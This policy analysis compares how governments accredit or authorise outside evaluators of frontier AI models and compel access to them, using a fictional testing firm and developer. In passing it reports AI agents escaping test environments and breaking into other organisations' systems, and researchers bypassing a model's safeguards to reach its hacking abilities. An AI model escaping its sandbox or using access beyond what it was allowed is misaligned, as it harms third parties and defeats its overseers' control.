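Its case against certifying processes was partly about cost. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the expense. Officials also thought that assurance firms combine processes in too many ways for one certificate to describe, and that a certificate might suggest a consensus about good practice where none exists. A firm might also hesitate to improve a method that had already been certified.

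They thought accrediting firms was promising but premature, because the services on offer varied too much for general requirements and too few standards existed. They considered accredited certification of management systems, which checks how an organisation runs itself, the most feasible route in the near term.

The variety of AI evaluation work is a weaker objection to accreditation than it looks, because UKAS accredits an organisation for a specific activity. Calder could seek accreditation for hacking tests without anyone writing rules that also suit bias auditors. The lack of standards is a more serious problem. The government's preferred option also has a gap, because certifying individuals shows little about the firm that employs them. Calder could employ fifteen certified professionals and still earn most of its income from Vantry, the fictional developer, or keep Vantry's secrets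 on a badly protected server. Accreditation would involve checking the firm's impartiality and its handling of confidential information directly.

The government gave UK AISI no part in approving anyone. According to the roadmap, the institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to pilot secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that let an evaluator work on a model without exposing confidential material. The roadmap also explains that the institute covers security risks from advanced AI and "evaluations conducted by developers", not assurance of AI in general. The roadmap came from UK AISI's own parent department, so this choice was deliberate.

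This arrangement is defensible for most of the market, since a firm that audits recruitment software has little need for the institute's knowledge of cyberattacks. But it serves firms like Calder badly, because the general scheme is unlikely to suit their work and the government body that understands the work doesn't vet anyone.

The government offered still less on access to models. It planned to map what information different kinds of assurance require, write guidance on good practice, and later "explore levers" for putting the guidance into effect. It did not propose to compel developers to give access to their models. The roadmap's one substantial sum was £11 million for a fund to support new assurance methods.

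### The first British accreditations for AI

A consortium to carry out the plan started work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists first-year tasks including a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and requirements on access to information. The founding members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. BCS does not name UK AISI as a founder, though the consortium also has observers. The trade association techUK, which leads the industry advisory group, places UK AISI with the National Physical Laboratory in the related work on innovation and measurement. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) also identifies AI auditing as the likely first subject for a professional certificate.

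UKAS was already building a new field of accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how an organisation manages its use of AI. To prepare, UKAS formed a technical committee, hired specialists under contract, and sent assessors to watch certification bodies at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers applied in the first group and twelve more in the second.

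ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported in late November 2025, almost two years after the standard appeared, that UKAS had given its first accreditation under the scheme to BSI. The certifier ISOQAR had also been accredited by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist (2026). In August 2026 UKAS extended PECB's accreditation to cover certificates for people who implement or audit these management systems, according to the company's own announcement (PECB, 2026). This is close to the roadmap's plan for individuals.

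UKAS needed no new Act for any of this. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines whether Vantry has sound procedures for managing AI, so Vantry could pass even if nobody had tested whether its model can hack into a bank.

### NIST's own accreditation programme

American law does not reserve accreditation for one body, and private accreditors such as ANAB operate alongside NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). NVLAP's rules are in 15 CFR part 285. The government's online text, eCFR's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program*, cites NIST's founding statute, 15 U.S.C. 272 and the sections after it, as the authority for the rules, so Congress does not have to approve each new field. NIST can also revise the rules with little formal process. When it amended part 285 in September 2020, it explained in the Federal Register (2020) that no law required it to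 invite public comment first.

NVLAP opens a field in response to legislation or a request from a government agency or private organisation, according to NIST's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP)*. If the request does not come from Congress, NIST must be satisfied that there is a need. Either CAISI or Calder could make the request.

Setting up a new accreditation programme can take more than two years. On 7 May 2019 the U-2 Federal Laboratory, a US military laboratory, asked NVLAP to consider a programme to evaluate the competence of Defense Department laboratories that check whether the parts of a major weapon system work together and whether the system is fit for its users. NIST (2019) invited comments at a public workshop that November, and NIST (2021) announced the programme in July 2021. AI developers release new models several times a year, so an evaluator's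 original test would be well out of date after a wait that long.

Once a field exists, a laboratory applies, pays the required fees and submits its management documents. Assessors who know the field then visit to examine records, question staff and watch demonstrations of the tests. They report any deficiencies, which the laboratory must resolve before NVLAP will accredit it. They judge the laboratory by ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, and by the test methods that NIST assembles for each field. Counsel Stack's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* also lists sections of part 285 on proficiency testing (comparing different laboratories' measurements of the same thing), monitoring visits, and the suspension or loss of accreditation.

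Several of NVLAP's existing fields involve software, including the security of IT products and the correctness of cryptographic modules, but none appears to cover the evaluation of AI models. In March, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five areas of focus: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. NIST's newer AI Technology Evaluation offers voluntary testing of models on data that it withholds from developers. NIST evaluates the models itself in that programme, which is useful to developers but does not establish whether an outside firm is competent.

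A 2024 bill in Congress would have created an advisory committee at the Commerce Department to work out what qualifications AI auditors should have and how they could gain accreditation, for example through licensing or certification. It would also have required NIST and the Commerce Secretary to study evaluators' methods, as Washington Technology's *Lawmaker set to introduce bill to standardize AI system testing* (2024) reported. The bill did not become law in that Congress, but NIST could do most of the same work under its existing powers by holding a workshop.

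If NVLAP accredited AI evaluators, firms would have reason to ask how separate it was from CAISI. Both belong to NIST, and CAISI tests models itself. An evaluator whose results had contradicted CAISI's might be uneasy about being inspected by another NIST programme.

### The voting-machine precedent

Voting machines offer a model in which NIST assesses laboratories but another agency accredits them. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the Election Assistance Commission and required it to provide for the testing and certification of voting systems by accredited laboratories. NIST's director evaluates independent, non-federal laboratories and proposes a list to the commission, which votes on each one. The commission may accredit a laboratory that is not on the list, but must publish an explanation. NIST continues to review the laboratories, but only a vote of the commission can revoke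 an accreditation. NVLAP carries out the technical assessments for NIST.

This arrangement would suit CAISI better than having the power to license evaluators itself. NIST's specialists judge whether a laboratory is competent, and a body with a legal mandate decides how to act on that judgement. A developer that voluntarily shares a model with CAISI would have less reason to fear it as a regulator.

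Besides its division of labour, the voting-machine scheme depends on federal guidelines for laboratories to test against and a federal certificate for machines that pass, both of which the 2002 Act provided for. Federal certification is optional for the states and has legal force only where a state requires it. Manufacturers also choose and pay the laboratories that test their machines, so the scheme does not resolve one of the main worries about AI auditors. No federal agency has the commission's role for AI. CAISI could copy the assessment half of the scheme today, but Congress would have to provide an agency that could act on the assessments.

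### Calder applies in London and Boston

Suppose Calder has an office in each city and wants accreditation for a single test. In the test, Calder gives a language model hacking tools and measures how often the model breaks into practice networks.

In London, Calder would apply to UKAS for assessment as a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. The memorandum already lists that standard, along with the inspection standard ISO/IEC 17020, so the government wouldn't need to agree to anything new. The regulation requires UKAS to evaluate an organisation that asks and to issue a certificate if it finds the organisation competent, so UKAS can't turn Calder away because the firm is small or its subject is unfashionable.

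It also requires UKAS to identify which activities it is competent to accredit. UKAS could therefore reasonably tell Calder that it has no assessors who understand hacking tests on language models and must first find some. UKAS needed specialists, a committee and a long pilot to prepare for ISO/IEC 42001, even though that standard already existed.

Calder would pay for the assessment, perhaps in advance. The 2009 regulations limit UKAS's fees to the cost of the work plus a fair contribution to its other spending. The people who decide on the certificate must not have carried out the assessment. If they refuse it, Calder has a month to appeal to UKAS. If it loses the appeal, it has three months to ask for a panel of three people from outside UKAS. The panel makes a recommendation, and UKAS's chief executive makes the final decision.

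Calder, in Boston, could not yet apply to NVLAP, because laboratories may apply only in fields that NVLAP has opened. It would first have to request a new field, show that there is a need for it, and take part in a workshop. If the process took as long as it did for weapons testing, Calder would wait over two years before it could apply. A letter of support from CAISI would probably help. Calder could instead go to a private accreditor such as ANAB, which also assesses testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025. ANAB would face the same shortage of people who know the subject, but it would not have to complete a federal procedure first.

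Calder might not need both certificates. UKAS and accreditors in many other countries have agreed to recognise one another's work, so a British certificate should carry weight with an American client.

The certificate itself would give Calder limited benefits. In Britain, Calder could use the national accreditation symbol, which includes the Royal Crown, and clients could find the firm on UKAS's public list. The government recommends that businesses and public authorities buy testing from accredited firms where they exist, so Calder might win more public contracts. In the United States, Calder could advertise its NVLAP accreditation but could not present it as a federal endorsement of any model it had tested.

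Neither certificate would oblige Vantry to open its systems, or UK AISI and CAISI to invite Calder to their own tests.

### Whether there is anything to accredit against

Critics of accrediting AI evaluators can now plausibly object that the field has no agreed methods. An accreditor is supposed to check that a laboratory does a test properly, but nobody has settled on a proper test for dangerous hacking skill. The government gave a similar reason in its roadmap.

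ISO/IEC 17025 partly resolves this problem because it does not confine laboratories to published methods. A laboratory may develop its own method if it documents and validates it, which means showing evidence that the method works for its intended use. Calder would have to show, for example, that it gets similar results when it repeats the test on the same model, that two staff members working separately get similar results, and that scores rise for models that other evidence shows to be better at hacking. It would also have to estimate the uncertainty in its scores. Frequent changes to the method need not invalidate the certificate, because accreditors can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory modify its methods within limits and under its own controls.

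Validation is hardest for the tests that matter most, such as Calder's hacking test. A model may score badly because it is a poor hacker, or because Calder gave it clumsy instructions and weak tools. A more skilful attacker might get much better results from the same model. Calder can report exactly which set-up it used, and an assessor can confirm that the report is accurate, but neither can rule out that an untried set-up would work better.

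The lack of consensus about dangerous capabilities is a strong objection to certifying models, because certification needs an agreed requirement for a model to meet. It is a much weaker objection to accrediting the laboratories that test models. Most of what a developer or regulator wants to know about a laboratory such as Calder, including whether it keeps proper records, protects secrets and can repeat its own results, doesn't depend on that consensus.

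This reply leaves one difficulty. If every laboratory validates its own method, Vantry can look for the accredited firm whose test is easiest to pass, and accreditation would make that test look more respectable than it deserves. The usual remedy is proficiency testing, and AI has an advantage here over many physical fields because an organiser can give every laboratory an identical copy of a model whose weights are public. If Calder found that the model broke into nine networks out of a hundred and another firm found that it broke into forty, both would have to explain their results, and an assessor would learn something that inspecting their paperwork could not reveal.

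In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory is an obvious candidate to organise such comparisons. In January 2026 the government gave it £10.5 million to lead a Centre for AI Measurement. The centre will develop practical tools for identifying and assessing AI risks (Horton 2026, *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement*). In the United States, NIST could adapt the hidden test data from its AI Technology Evaluation. Neither organisation would need a power to compel developers, because the comparisons could use models that anyone can download.

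## 2025 and 2026: institutes and offices whose powers come from legislation

Vantry, the fictional developer, can't simply refuse to let officials examine a model it sells in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand information about a model, evaluate it and fine a developer who refuses. South Korea and Japan have since passed AI laws, but neither goes nearly as far. South Korea's law gives its safety institute a statutory basis, while Japan's did not change its institute.

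### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The Act's strictest duties apply to the most capable of these, the models "with systemic risk". Most of the legal powers belong to the Commission as a whole. The AI Office may run an evaluation, but the Commission requests the access, appoints any experts and imposes the fines.

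The European Commission's first power, under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, is to request the technical documentation that a developer must keep, or any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

The second is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation when a developer's answers to an information request are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission may then request access through an API (a connection that lets software send queries to the model) or by other technical means, "including source code".

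That wording did not specify what a developer would have to hand over, and different audits need different kinds of access. The Commission addressed this in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Each decision that requests access must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. Access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may also tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that Vantry could not study the test while it was under way. None of the voluntary agreements described so far offers testers this much access in writing.

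The third power comes from Article 93, which lets the European Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern. A request to withdraw a model has to meet only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate, although a court would presumably want strong evidence before upholding one. If the developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

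The Act calls all of these "requests", but Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a developer who intentionally or negligently withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Vantry turned over €2 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €60 million by keeping the evaluators out. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

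Under the implementing regulation, in urgent cases that involve a risk of serious damage, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. This makes it less attractive for a developer in a hurry to release a profitable model to pay €60 million to avoid a bad result.

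### Whom the Commission may send, and whom it may not approve

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. Of the bodies compared here, it comes closest to having a statutory power to vet outside evaluators, because the implementing regulation sets out what the Commission must check before appointing them.

Suppose Calder, the fictional testing firm, wants the work. The Commission would weigh whether Calder shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and what contracts it has had with Vantry or any other developer over at least the previous twelve months. A past contract would not automatically exclude Calder. A strict ban would probably have excluded many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Calder would have to declare its interests, show that it has security protocols, and keep what it learns confidential.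 Vantry could submit objections, and the Commission could end the appointment if Calder's independence came into serious doubt.

The Commission may keep a standing list of experts who have answered an open call, and choose from it without holding another competition. It may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. That panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

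A place on the list would still differ from accreditation, because it would make Calder eligible for work from only one client, the Commission. Calder would gain access to Vantry's systems only when the Commission had its own reason to evaluate Vantry, and Vantry could ignore the list when choosing an outside evaluator for its own purposes. The AI Office's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on the qualifications and independence that such evaluators need. The office has also sought expert advice on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for another workshop. Neither exercise gives it the power to approve firms for the market.

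The AI Act has an approval scheme for a different kind of auditor, called "notified bodies", which assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as AI components in medical devices, before the manufacturer may sell them. Each member state appoints a notifying authority, which examines applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them. The state may have its national accreditation body assess the applicants, much as British ministers might ask UKAS. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The Commission can also investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt, but the AI Office does not approve notified bodies.

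If Calder won approval from, say, the Irish authority, it could assess high-risk products within the scope of its designation. It would gain no authority over Vantry's general-purpose model, which comes under a separate chapter of the Act. Notified bodies will also have little to do under the Act for some time, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Even then, most developers of systems in the first group will be able to do their own assessments.

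### The first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to its FAQ *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

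The requests fell into two groups. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models and concerned safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked what access they give to external evaluators and how they act on outsiders' safety recommendations. The second group went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Accounts of the EU's response to AI safety incidents often cite that figure, which exaggerates how many developers have had to answer questions about their safety testing.

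It is not entirely clear whether the Commission could have penalized a developer for ignoring the first letter. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", a term from EU competition law, where a company may leave a simple request unanswered without penalty. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the same rule for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, has no separate category for simple requests and obliges the developer to supply the information. According to Euractiv, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying. Virkkunen said that all the companies replied.

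On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments that summer and entered other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A power to demand information is of limited use when the developer doesn't have the information, which seems to me the best practical argument for the power to test.

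Virkkunen also told reporters, as quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. The Act requires these developers to evaluate their models and test them adversarially, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. The expectation of independent external evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which allows exceptions and which developers sign voluntarily as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Vantry could decline to sign and try to satisfy the Commission by other means.

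By November 2026 the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. It was still building secure environments where it could test models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Even when those environments are ready, American law could weaken the power to test by blocking European access. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of negotiation before it could test Mythos, an Anthropic model that the US government had largely kept from leaving the country. An EU official conceded anonymously that this could happen again. Fining a developer would not help much if its own government had forbidden it to comply.

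The other problem is when the Act starts to apply. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that it does not apply while a developer is still researching and testing a model. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the news agency AFP that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. That condition covers a model that has already caused trouble, but not one that officials would merely like to examine before release. UK AISI has no statutory basis, but it tests some models before release because developers let it. A voluntary agreement may therefore give testers access to a model earlier than the AI Act can.

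### South Korea: an institute in the statute book

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, it calls on the Minister of Science and ICT to "establish, designate, or operate" a safety institute that researches and analyses AI risks. The institute had opened in November 2024, so the Act gave a legal basis to an existing office.

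Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* says South Korea's institute will "oversee" assessments of safety and trust, which sounds like authority over whoever carries them out. Article 12 of the Act gives it more limited tasks, mostly research on risks, evaluation methods and standards, along with international cooperation. In September 2025, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, urged Korea to amend Article 12 to authorise the institute to evaluate AI systems after deployment, monitor failures and publish its findings. This recommendation suggests that the institute did not clearly have that authority already.

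The National Assembly amended the Act three months later. According to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025), most of the changes gave a legal basis to initiatives the government had already announced, including a national AI research institute.

The Act gives some powers of compulsion to the ministry, which can inspect companies and order them to correct violations. A company that refuses an inspection or disobeys an order risks a fine, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, a trivial amount for a large developer, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The ministry is free to ask the institute's staff for technical help with an inspection, but Vantry would be answering to the ministry.

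Calder would gain little from the Korean Act. The Act lets the ministry support organisations that verify or certify AI systems on a voluntary basis, and it encourages companies to use them, but it does not authorise the institute to decide which organisations are qualified.

### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan's Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, which the Diet passed in May 2025, mainly promotes AI. It created a strategy headquarters under the Prime Minister and required a national plan. The government may study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and may give companies guidance and advice based on its findings. Companies that use AI in their business have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

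Japan's government opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, before the Act, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body attached to the economy ministry. The Act gave the institute no inspectors and no power to issue orders. The institute mostly writes guidance, including 2024 guides on what an AI safety evaluation should cover and on red-teaming. It also takes part in the international network's joint tests.

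The institute's guides could matter more for accreditation than for access, since a public guide to red-teaming gives a laboratory a start on the documented method that an accreditor will ask for. A Japanese accreditor could use the guides to assess Calder without a change in the law. Vantry could still refuse Calder access to its model, and the duty to cooperate would give Calder no claim against Vantry.

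### Eight bodies compared

The table compares these three with the institutes of Canada, Singapore, India, France and Australia. The entries for those five come from each government's announcement of its institute and describe the institutes' legal position when they were founded, which later legislation may change.

| Body | Legal basis | Compelled access | Power to accredit evaluators | Source |
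|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office | AI Act, 2024 | Yes, through the Commission, with fines | No; the Commission vets only the experts it appoints | European Commission on Article 92; European Commission on Article 101 |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act, in force 2026 | None of its own; the ministry can inspect | None | Stimson Center; Cooley; ITIF |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024; the 2025 Act did not create it | None | None | Text of the 2025 Act |
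| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | None | None | Announcement, November 2024 |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Designation of a university research centre | None | None | Announcement, May 2024 |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Part of the government's IndiaAI programme | None | None | Announcement, January 2025 |
| France: INESIA | Government decision that joined existing public bodies | None of its own; the Commission's powers apply in France | None | Announcement, early 2025 |
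| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Government decision | None | None | Announcement, November 2025 |

Canada came closest to following the EU with legislation of its own. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to hire an independent auditor if the minister suspected a violation. Regulations would have set the auditor's qualifications. The bill died when the Prime Minister had Parliament prorogued in January 2025, two months after Canada's AI safety institute opened.

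Korea's statute names an institute and assigns it work, but gives it no power over developers. The EU's statute imposes duties on developers, backs them with fines and gives an official body the job of enforcing them. Being named in law gives an institute some protection if a minister loses interest in it. The Korean wording weakens that protection, because a minister who may "designate" an institute can presumably move the role elsewhere. Several American bills would similarly name CAISI in law without giving it power over developers.

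A body can also have a power without a legislature ever naming it. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme could accredit Calder if NIST opened the field to accreditation, but the Korean institute could not, even though it has its own article in an AI law.

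## 2026: the US government acts through orders and export rules

CAISI gained no new power over developers in 2026, but other parts of the executive branch began to influence when companies released their most capable models and who could use them. President Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, his Commerce Secretary used export law against Anthropic, and in September the heads of several AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. None of these measures set a standard for outside evaluators.

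### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. The order relies on his general authority under the Constitution and federal law. Biden had based his 2023 reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, but Trump's order cites no comparable statute and puts no duty on developers.

Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

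The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, giving the government two days of access would still fit the order's terms.

The order mentions neither CAISI nor outside evaluators, so it gives CAISI no role in vetting them. It mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, once, in a list of bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The NSA's director does not have to consult NIST before designating a model.

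The order is meant to give "trusted partners" early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company, for example, would use the model to find holes in its own systems. It would not be expected to report on whether the model was safe, as an evaluator would.

Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, so it does not stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

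The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, and the review may be too short to find the risks. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as exceeding any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry. The order's text makes that hard to accept, because participation is voluntary, whereas Biden's order compelled companies to report their training plans and test results. The description better fits how the government acted over the following weeks.

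In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes the more basic objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also sets no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can properly assess whether a company deserves the title.

Liu wants the Defense Department to designate federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors. These are laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that outside institutions run for the government. Their agreements restrict other work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

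This proposal comes closest, of the ideas for improving the order, to public vetting of assessors, and it probably needs no new Act because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. Those contracts are also its weakness, because the centers would be independent of developers but would depend on the department that contains the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. The proposal would also do little for Calder, the fictional testing firm, because the designations would go to government laboratories and the published criteria would cover early users of models, not people who test them.

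### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic would also need a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that the letter followed a warning to officials from an American company, which said researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. A competent outside tester might have settled that dispute in public, but Commerce did not publish its reasons.

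Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which Commerce privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control semiconductor sales to specific buyers in China. The department had never before used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

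The letter cited two legal provisions, but neither fits Lutnick's restriction well. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick's restriction was broader and applied even to a Canadian lawyer.

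It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites a 2016 rule in which Commerce's export bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would make little sense if the bureau already had that power.

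The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which people collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train an imitation. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, access begins to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from the finished version, yet the regulations do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is persuasive, although a court might see distillation differently if it has become much easier than that kind of reverse engineering.

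An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its statutory authority.

### Why a power to block is not a power to inspect

Lutnick's letter controlled who could receive the models. It did not require Anthropic to hand them over for testing, open its records or admit evaluators. Export law applies to transfers, so if Vantry, the fictional developer, kept a model inside the company and used only American staff, it would need no licence, however dangerous the model was. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone exporting a model. Commerce can investigate suspected breaches of export rules, but those investigations establish who received an item and don't test what it can do, as a safety evaluation would.

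The government can still use its power to block models to bargain for access. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. He did not elaborate, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had promised tests, advance notice or just more meetings. Lutnick's letter did not address Fable 5.

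On the same day, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but the description fits OpenAI and GPT-5.6, which the administration delayed and then approved, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The developer said it was acting at the government's request, but cited no order. It called the restriction a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had taken two products off the market in response to a letter.

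At a House hearing in July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). On this account, the framework is voluntary, but a developer that refuses it risks losing its foreign customers.

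CAISI's role is disputed. When Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that another part of Commerce, CAISI, was responsible for assessment. He insisted that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. Transformer describes CAISI as "only peripherally involved" and attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the President's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

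The two accounts are compatible, because CAISI could have supplied evidence without having much influence on the decision. Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and that Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was briefed on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards. No law required Lutnick to seek CAISI's findings, follow them or explain why he had not. Kessler told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, because none was required.

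Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The ban may have been incomplete or come late in the month, because NIST's web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But if the center cannot publish its results on American models, outsiders will find it hard to check whether a restriction like the one on Fable was justified.

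### The White House Accord and the center's new name

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that each company is to maintain internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, commission independent external assessments, and create an independent board committee that receives the audit reports and makes sure the company fixes any reported problems. The accord is voluntary and only "morally binding".

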